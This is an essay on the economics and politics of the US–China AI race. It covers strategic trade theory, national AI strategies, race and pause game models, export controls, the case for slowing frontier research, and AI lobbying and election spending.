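AI has the high fixed costs that Krugman's example depends on, and only a few companies can afford them at the frontier. But the market has had room for more than one company. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year, with Google and others close behind, so subsidizing one company probably wouldn't drive out the rest.

A subsidy would be even less likely to drive out a rival country. In the example, Boeing leaves because it cares only about profit. Suppose instead that the US government values having an aircraft industry at 20 for military reasons and covers Boeing's losses. Boeing then keeps producing, and Europe has paid 10 for Airbus to earn 5.

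Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that American limits on chip sales pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41% of it. Chan says the limits slowed Chinese labs down but may have sped up China's chip industry.

In Krugman's aircraft example, all the buyers live outside the countries that make the aircraft, whereas Americans and Chinese are among the biggest users of AI. When a government helps pay for a cheap AI model, users in other countries get some of the benefit. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba gives away, so if Beijing is subsidising Qwen, Airbnb benefits too.

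The best policy also depends on how firms compete. In Brander and Spencer's model, firms choose how much to produce. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if firms instead set prices, the best policy is usually to tax the domestic exporter, because the tax discourages a price war. Prices for AI models have fallen quickly, so a government subsidy could easily lower prices abroad instead of raising profits at home.

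Another reason Krugman gave for helping such industries is that they create knowledge other firms can use without paying. This gives the country that pays an advantage only if the knowledge stays there, and in AI much of it spreads abroad. Chinese labs have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and American researchers read the discoveries that Chinese labs publish. These spillovers are a good reason to fund research, but they give a country little reason to expect a national advantage from it.

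Strategic trade policy would fit AI much better if one lab could get so far ahead that the others gave up. The market so far shows no sign that this is about to happen, although people who expect AI to automate its own development think it could.

### What the official strategies aim for

The US strategy is the most open about seeking to lead. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set world standards and gain economic and military advantages. It promises fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power, and tighter control over the chips that rivals can buy. An order signed the same month set up a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software.

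The plan also covers adoption at length. It identifies slow uptake by large, established organisations as a bottleneck and proposes test sites where companies can try AI under relaxed rules. In November 2025, a further order launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up science by combining federal data with the national laboratories' supercomputers. The federal government largely leaves frontier models to private labs and their investors.

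Beijing's main AI targets are for how widely the technology is used. The State Council's AI Plus programme of August 2025 aims for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves everything else, and are not trying to build AGI.

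Chan describes China as running several races at once. Its labs are working to get more out of fewer chips. They also give models away so that developers around the world will build on them, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face. Manufacturers are putting AI into cars, drones and robots, and one company, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China's latest five-year plan makes robotics a priority, with support from a new $138 billion state venture fund. In the race for chips, the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around US controls.

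Download counts overstate the success of open models. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 survey in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI used open-source models from any country. However, open models have recently made large gains on some services popular with heavy users.

It is hard to tell whether China prefers adoption or has settled for it because it lacks chips. Chan thinks both are true. An article in American Affairs argues that Americans should take seriously that the choice may be sincere. The answer matters for any agreement, because a government that has settled for second place might rejoin the race as soon as it had the chips. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already talk about reaching AGI.

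The EU is spending to get closer to the frontier while most of its companies are still learning to use AI. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 set a target of at least tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, large enough to train very big models. By November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was planning seven for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed that Europe have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness.

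Fifteen per cent would be a larger share than China has now. But €30 billion is a small fraction of what each of the largest American cloud companies spends in a year, so the gigafactories alone won't give Europe that share. A separate strategy, Apply AI, promotes adoption in fields such as health care, manufacturing and energy. Adoption is a cheaper goal and doesn't require a European lab to match OpenAI.

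### Krugman's case against national competitiveness

Krugman came to think that politicians were misusing ideas like his aircraft example. His 1994 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, argued that countries don't compete the way companies do, because a country that can't match its rivals doesn't go out of business. Pepsi also sells almost nothing to Coca-Cola's workers, whereas the US and its trading partners are each other's customers and suppliers. People in a large economy mostly buy what their own country produces, so their living standards depend on domestic productivity and hardly at all on outperforming other countries.

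Krugman argued more bluntly elsewhere that people who compare countries to corporations use strategic trade theory merely to support their argument.

By this reasoning, a Chinese factory's gain from AI isn't an American loss. If AI makes Chinese robots cheaper, American firms that buy robots benefit, though American robot makers may not. American incomes depend on whether American firms become more productive. A government that tries to "win" by restricting trade or paying for unprofitable data centres could easily make its own people poorer.

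The argument is more convincing about income than about power. Krugman accepted that countries compete for status and influence, and military strength, unlike living standards, is relative. If a rival's AI could break into a country's banks and power stations, cheap imports would not make up for the threat. Much of the talk about AI competitiveness is really about security, and its supporters would do better to defend it on security grounds than to promise higher wages.

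### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that earlier industrial revolutions shifted the balance of power toward the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely. These technologies, such as electricity and computing, are useful in almost every industry. A common alternative view is that countries get ahead by dominating new industries.

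Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century and had outstanding scientists, but the US overtook the other powers. Ding argues that it did so because it spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of chip, and many people expected it to overtake the US. It never did, which Ding attributes to American companies using computers more widely.

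The theory rests on a few cases, each with many other possible explanations. Japan's financial crash and ageing population, for example, would have held it back however well it used computers. Still, the evidence on AI fits the theory well. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman told 冯 that perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from it, and that even if models stopped improving, the economy would be using only a small part of what they can do. If so, a country could slow frontier research considerably and still have years of productivity growth ahead from existing models.

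One reply is that a country can't adopt what others refuse to sell. In June 2026, foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's newest models overnight. This is a reasonable argument for having some domestic supply, or a stock of open models that no foreign government can switch off. A country doesn't need to be first for that, since a model a year behind the best would handle most of the same tasks.

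A more serious reply is that AI could break the historical pattern by automating research. Electricity took decades to raise productivity because people had to redesign factories and train engineers. AI agents might do much of that work, so a shortage of engineers would matter less. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become lasting because AI can help make better AI.

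The more AI speeds up growth, the more income a country loses by getting it late. Suppose one country always gets each improvement a year after another. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, the follower's income is about 1% lower than it would be without the lag. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the same lag would leave the follower's income 23% below the leader's. The lag would probably also get longer if the leader's AI sped up further AI research.

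So far there is good evidence for the first step of this argument but little for the last. AI clearly speeds up some research, and Carollo and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes result in mathematics and the use of AI to develop AI. But Chinese labs have stayed within several months of American ones despite having much less compute, which suggests that followers also benefit from the leader's progress. Growth of 30% would also require factories, power stations and laboratories to expand at roughly that rate. Ding's theory seems the better guide to the next few years, but it would become a poor one if AI did most research and engineering.

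### What a government with no rival would choose

A government would have reasons to develop frontier AI even without a rival. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models the choice in *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. Society can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop, which ends both the growth and the danger.

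If society stops after *T* years, it has survived with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk. Consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate. Jones chooses *T* to make the chance of survival times the value of life at that level of consumption, *u*(*c*), as large as possible. The best time to stop is when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* · *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 in the US today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra purchase means less to them. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

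How soon that happens depends on a number called *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

If *γ* is 1, doubling a rich person's consumption is worth as much as doubling a poor person's, and a one-in-three chance of extinction seems acceptable in exchange for enormous wealth. If *γ* is 2, which many economists find more plausible, society stops within five years. At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start, for either value of *γ*.

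Jones finds that people should accept much more extinction risk if AI greatly reduces mortality than if it only raises incomes. With *γ* at 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a total risk of at most 14%. But if AI also cured diseases, people would be trading one risk of death for another. Someone who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate extinction in return for doubling the years they had left. A person who also cares about all the generations that extinction would prevent should accept much less risk than that.

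The simple model allows no spending on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier model by Jones in which societies put more of their research into safety as they get richer. The rising share of research devoted to health suggests that they do. The paper also describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which faster growth can reduce the total danger by making a society rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner. That argument works only if the society survives the dangerous years and changes its priorities afterwards.

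Adding a second country to Jones's model shows that rivalry can increase the risk of extinction even when there is no prize for winning. Suppose AI carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction, two countries each cause half of it, and each gets growth only from its own AI. A single world government would not start using AI. But each country, acting alone, can remove only one percentage point of the risk by stopping, so it weighs 10% growth against a 1% risk. With *γ* at 2, both countries use AI for four and a half years, which exposes the world to a 9% risk of extinction.

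## What a country would lose by slowing down alone

In Jones's model, a country gains only from its own AI and loses nothing when a rival gets richer, but governments rarely see it that way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives each country a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* measures how much the rival's capability hurts it. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone loses whenever *ψ* is above zero.

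Suppose two countries each start with a capability of 100 and can add 20 in a year, and *ψ* is 0.5. Each starts with a payoff of 50, and if both race, each ends with 60. A country that pauses while its rival races ends with 40, which is less than it started with, even though its own AI is as good as before.

A country that pauses alone ends up 20 below what it would have had by racing. This gap is the same at any value of *ψ* because the formula assumes that a country's pause has no effect on its rival. However, *ψ* does affect how a joint pause compares with a joint race. At 0.5, a joint pause leaves each country with 50, which is worse than the 60 from a joint race. Both countries prefer a joint pause only if *ψ* is above 1, meaning that a rival's gain hurts a country more than an equal gain of its own helps.

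The formula leaves out catastrophe and treats capability as a single number that turns directly into power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. A lead can even endanger the country that holds it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a rival's sudden advantage could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals, so both sides might also expect to win.

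### How far ahead the United States is

Most recent estimates put the US lead over China at between four months and a year. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives four to eight months. The writer Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), and Amodei gives six to 12.

The US lead looks smaller when measured by test scores. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford's AI Index puts it at 2.7%. These percentages can't be converted into months, and they understate the lead on tests where the best models already score close to the maximum.

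The gap also depends on the task. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts thought it could bring China within weeks of the US (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models. But American and British government testers found it well behind at cyberattacks (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government worried about cyberattacks on its power stations should care more about that result than about an average of general tests.

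The US has several times as much compute as China. Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, uses a ratio of about six to one, which compares the chips installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

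China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The think tank CFR projected that, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, Huawei would produce 4% as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

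### How a lead leaks

Models and ideas cross borders much more easily than chips do. The most direct route is an open-weight release, in which a company publishes the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run or modify it. Moonshot did this with K3, which CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* calls the best open-weight model at the time. American labs could study it as freely as anyone else.

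The leading American labs keep their best weights secret, but Chinese labs can still copy their models through distillation. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distillation and from algorithms that Americans discovered. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. China currently trails the US by four to eight months, so without American work to copy, it would progress at one-third to two-thirds of its current speed.

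This changes the result of Catalini and colleagues' formula. If half of every American gain reaches China and *ψ* is 1, a US advance of 20 also strengthens China by 10. The US gives up a net 10 by pausing, half of what the formula implies. If *ψ* were above 2, the US would do better to pause, even with no risk of catastrophe.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. For now this probably helps the US, because higher pay and more compute attract many Chinese researchers to American labs, as Wang points out. A long American slowdown could make those labs less attractive by leaving researchers less compute for experiments.

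Theft is potentially the worst leak, since a rival that stole a model could close most of the gap overnight. Parrack argues, citing a 2024 RAND study, that labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. If so, a faster American lab may simply give China a better model to steal. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing research while rushing to improve security could leave the US further ahead once AI surpasses human abilities. That would work only if labs used the time to improve security, which was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for its six-week delay.

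### What export controls can protect

The US tries to protect its lead in compute by controlling chip exports, but the controls have changed direction twice in a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed them for Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the frontier, and began to consider sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (IST, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that selling China as many H200s as the policy allows would more than triple the country's projected processing power for 2026. About 280,000 of the chips would give the Chinese lab DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March.

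In November the department tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese firms had been using American chips in other countries' data centres, which the older limits on shipments did not prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it supplies "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that dealers will pass them on.

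Rhodium Group estimates how the ratio of American to Chinese compute would change under two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through US cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
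| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If strict controls speed up China's chip industry, as Chan thinks they may have done already, the realistic choice for 2030 is between supervised renting with slow Chinese growth and strict controls with fast Chinese growth. Either would give the US a five-to-one advantage. Strict controls would still give the US a much larger advantage in 2027 than supervised renting would, so they are most useful to someone who expects the decisive years to come soon.

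Anthropic argues for tighter controls and action against copying, and thinks a secure American lead would also make it easier to engage China on safety. According to Rhodium, if AI that builds its own successors is as powerful and dangerous as Anthropic believes, the US can safely slow down only if something slows China too.

### The case that the US can afford to pace

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, argues that the US can slow down without giving up its main advantage, which is its compute rather than its research lead of a few months. In the slowdown he describes, labs would cap the compute they use for research but keep selling AI.

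- **Speed.** Going too fast has already cost OpenAI weeks or months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier lab might lose less time.
- **Security.** A slower pace gives labs time to protect their models from theft.
- **Research.** A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so Parrack estimates that this makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.
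- **Use.** Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many of them in its economy and armed forces.

The point about speed is the least convincing. OpenAI's accidents show that haste can cause setbacks, but a lab that cut its research compute by two-thirds would have to avoid a great many accidents to make up for the loss.

The research estimate is more useful because it gives a rough idea of how far a lab could slow down. Parrack's numbers fit a rule in which speed rises with the square root of compute, so a US lab with twice its rival's research compute would work about 1.4 times as fast. In Dean and Larsen's example of pacing, a lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 66% to 20%. If an American lab did this while its Chinese rival stayed at 66%, the American lab would still have about 1.06 times as much research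 compute. It would keep its current lead, but that lead would barely grow.

Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the US has 9, and each country spends half a unit on research. The US then has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Competing American labs would duplicate some of each other's work, however. If five of them each matched China's whole research budget, the ratio would still be 13 to 1.

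### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack raises the possibility that China pools its compute and the US can't, which would remove most of the US research advantage. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and that the five American developers with the most compute average less than a tenth each. A single project with all of China's compute could therefore have more compute than those developers do on average.

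But a pooled project would leave China with very little compute for anything else, and its companies would have to hand over chips they use to serve customers. Parrack's point about use would then apply even more strongly. The US could also respond by letting its labs share research, although competition law and rivalry between them would make that slow.

Export controls might fail while the US was slowing down. In Rhodium's least favourable case, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls to three to one by 2030. If the ratio between individual labs shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, an American lab at full speed would be only about 8% faster than its Chinese rival, which would leave almost no room for pacing. Chip production grows over years, which would give Washington some warning, but large H200 sales could change the balance much sooner. A government that wanted to pace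 would therefore have to decide on chip exports at the same time.

The third objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. Suppose China got three months ahead before anyone noticed. With research 1.9 times as fast, the US would gain 0.9 months on China every month and catch up in a little over three months. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both countries have equally capable AI, and China would have better models helping with its research. If those models improved their successors quickly, the US might never catch up. While it was behind, the US would get some protection from having more AI systems at work than China, unless the better Chinese models could outwit them.

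Parrack's case is therefore strong for a moderate slowdown that begins while the US is well ahead in compute. It is weaker if the slowdown continues once AI does most of the research, because a small lead in models might then matter more than a large lead in chips.

### How long a lone slowdown could last

The AI Futures Project also supports slowing down at home, but thinks that doing so without China can provide at most about a year of extra time. The US could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. An international agreement could provide years or even decades.

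Parrack and the AI Futures Project disagree less than they seem to. An American lab could in principle slow to Chinese speed and stay there for as long as it has more compute, but that speed may itself be dangerous. If the 18-month takeoff in Gan's model took 1.9 times as long, it would last about 34 months, whereas three labs under a common rule would have chosen 69 months. So the US could keep up with China and still be moving about twice as fast as Gan's model implies it should.

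Forecasts of risk also suggest that acting alone would avoid a large part of the danger but leave a larger part in place. In the worked example that gave Gan the 75% risk, the AI Futures Project supposes that good domestic regulation could cut it to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Gan's model gives 47% for a rule that allows at most twelve months' delay. The two estimates are not independent.

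Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent a takeover and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, which would require China's agreement.

### Why many in China distrust the idea

Chinese commentators often describe American talk of slowing down as an attempt to hold China back. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, written for the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) interviewed several who argued that Amodei, who wants to slow down, and the US officials who refuse to do so both aim to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that each company wanted the others to slow down, but predicted that none really would. China's foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation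 and vicious competition" would hamper good global governance.

This suspicion has some basis. Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace and tighter limits on chips for China. From Beijing, the combination looks like a plan to slow China down much more than the United States. But Ma's prediction was too sweeping. OpenAI had already paused its training for two weeks, and Anthropic put off a training run two months later, with no promise from any rival.

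The *Global Times* chooses experts who support the party's position, so the article is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders say in private. But it shows a difficulty for any American president who wants China to slow down too. Strict export controls make it safer for the US to slow down first, but they also make China less likely to believe that safety is the reason. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American policy that looks like containment could help turn China into the rival that the policy is meant to guard against.

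### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger.

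With *A* at 10, *B* at 4, *x* at 25% and *c* at 1, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Country 2 at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 at baseline** | 7, 7 | 4.5, 7.5 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7.5, 4.5 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the game is one whenever

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is what a country gains from a better chance of being first, which is 1.5 here. If *c* rises to 2, accelerating alone yields 6.5, less than the 7 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to break an agreement. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so this is an assurance game.

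In this model, no country should slow down alone, however large *c* becomes. The cancellation effect applies here too. Once a rival accelerates, a country that holds back doesn't reduce the danger and gives up 1.5 in expected winnings.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. With *c* at 1, and assuming both speeds are equally profitable until AGI arrives, the threat deters acceleration if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can react is below two-thirds. Each country must also be able to detect acceleration in time. Restraint would be easier to sustain if slow, reliable development brought higher profits, and harder if accelerating alone did.

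### When a pause can be in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful result for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins, while a country that pauses takes every precaution and carries no risk. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. The model also includes how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead one country is, and how uncertain the route to superintelligence is.

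The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty. Each cell gives the value of *C* above which a country prefers to pause.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Leader, if the follower pauses | Leader, if the follower races | Follower, if the leader pauses | Follower, if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
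| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13 |
| 88% | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16 |

Two equal countries can sustain a joint pause if a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To pause alone, either would have to think it 8.9 times as bad. That is a demanding condition, but someone who expects human extinction might well think a catastrophe that bad. If the winner gained only 70% as much, the 8.9 would fall to 5.9, and with twice the uncertainty it would fall to 2.2.

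A lead makes it much easier to pause alone. With an 88% chance of winning, the leader would pause even against a racing follower if *C* were above 1.4. But if *C* were below 3.6, the follower would keep racing in the hope of overtaking. A follower has little reason to pause alone at any plausible *C*, since it would give up most of its chance of winning and reduce the danger only slightly.

The two models differ in what a country gets by slowing down while its rival races. In the RAND model, slowing down alone does not reduce the danger. In the moratorium model, a leader with a 73% chance of winning still wins 38% of the time if it pauses. Because it then wins safely, pausing reduces the risk from 15% to about 9%. RAND's result changes in the same way if two racing countries cause more danger than one. For example, if *c* is 3 when one country accelerates and 5 when both do, a country facing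 an accelerating rival gets 2.5 by holding back and 2 by accelerating, so it holds back.

The moratorium model makes restraint look better by assuming that a country that has paused can still win. Under a real ban on frontier research, that country could win only if its rival also failed. The model therefore fits careful development better than a complete halt, and it supports a moratorium less strongly than its title suggests. But it also leaves out the leakage of research between countries. If slower American research also slowed China, a lone American slowdown would reduce the danger by more than either model implies.

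Governments act on their own estimate of *C*, which may be far below what researchers fear. The paper cites polls, open letters and safety summits as signs that concern is rising. But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

### Whether labs would move abroad

A national limit would achieve less if labs could escape it by moving abroad. Data centres are the hardest part of their operations to move, and most of the world's AI compute is in the US, much of it under long contracts. Owners could still use their chips to serve customers under pacing, so they would have little reason to leave.

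A lab might instead keep its business at home and train its next model in a rented data centre abroad. To prevent this, a limit would have to apply to the company wherever it operates. The November export rule gives Washington some leverage. Buyers headquartered in the US don't need the new licences for the five added countries if the seller reports the sale. An American lab could expand into Malaysia under this exemption, but would lose it by moving its headquarters to Singapore. Congress or the Commerce Department could also make future chip licences conditional on obeying a research limit.

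If the United States limited frontier AI research on its own, money and researchers could leave quickly. Investors could sell their shares in American labs within a day, but they would find few foreign labs near the frontier to buy instead, and the closest are Chinese. American labs would therefore be more likely to pay more for capital than to lose it. Researchers who came for the compute might go home or join a foreign start-up, taking what they know with them. No country has yet imposed such a limit, so nobody knows how many would leave.

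### What smaller countries could lose or gain

A country with no frontier lab gives up little by restraining its own research. It can still use other countries' models, and its decision hardly changes the danger to the world. A country that hopes to catch up loses more. If the European Union limited frontier research alone, for example, it would weaken the case for its planned AI gigafactories and probably lose some researchers to the US.

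Smaller countries have more at stake in what the superpowers do. In the terms of RAND's model, a country that cannot be first receives *B* whoever wins and incurs *c* if anyone accelerates. It therefore gains when others hold back, without giving up any chance of winning, as long as the delay doesn't greatly reduce its benefits from better AI.

Countries that supply AI hardware and data centres would feel a slowdown more directly. Taiwan and South Korea sell AI hardware, so a cap on total compute would hurt them more than a rule that moved existing chips from research to serving customers. Malaysia and Thailand stand to lose Chinese customers for their data centres under the November rule. They could replace some of that business with American companies looking for more capacity, and a US limit that didn't apply to American companies abroad would give those companies another reason to come.

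## How commercial interests and the fear of falling behind shape AI law

Even if the United States could slow its labs without losing its lead, Congress or the president would have to choose to do so. The companies a limit would affect can afford to fight it, and they can tell officials that it would help China.

### Who has a reason to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how a small group with a lot at stake can defeat a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five labs a total of $10 billion and give 300 million people benefits worth a total of $15 billion, leaving the country better off. Each lab stands to lose $2 billion, which justifies hiring many lobbyists, while each citizen stands to gain $50. Few people will campaign hard for $50 that they would get anyway if others did the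 work.

Fast AI development creates a similar imbalance. Much of the profit goes to a few companies and their investors, and it can arrive within months. The harm could affect almost everyone, but no one knows when it might happen, and most of those people belong to no group that represents them on AI.

The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because many of the benefits of AI are thinly spread too. Patients who would gain from faster medical research are no better organised than the people who would suffer from an accident. A large group can also organise if a few rich members pay for it, as Anthropic and some other donors have done for supporters of stricter rules. Some of the harms are local. People who live near a planned data centre already share a council, so they can organise much more easily than people who worry about losing control of AI.

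### What the companies spend on lobbying

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company.

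Lobbying spending rose again over the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. By then members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them meant to reduce its harms.

These are small sums for such large companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying as it earned in one hour. It could have spent a hundred times more if it had thought that would help.

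The totals also don't show how much of the lobbying opposed regulation. The *Financial Times* describes the companies' aims as limiting regulation and influencing the rules on data centres and advanced models. But Anthropic also lobbies for binding safety tests, so some of this money funds lobbying for opposing positions.

### Election money on both sides

Most of the money in elections goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That money came from two networks.

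| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Money raised | $80.8 million | More than $80 million by June 2026 |

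The total for Leading the Future comes from a tracker run by Citation Needed, and the total for Public First comes from the group itself, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Neither total covers all political spending on AI. Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) uses a wider definition and counts 17 groups that had raised more than $237 million by June.

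According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), Leading the Future's supporters want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. They present this as a patriotic cause. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the billionaires funding such groups say they are trying to stop the US from losing to China.

Fortune (2026) cited a June count in which groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, against $22 million by groups favouring the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but that was not true of election spending.

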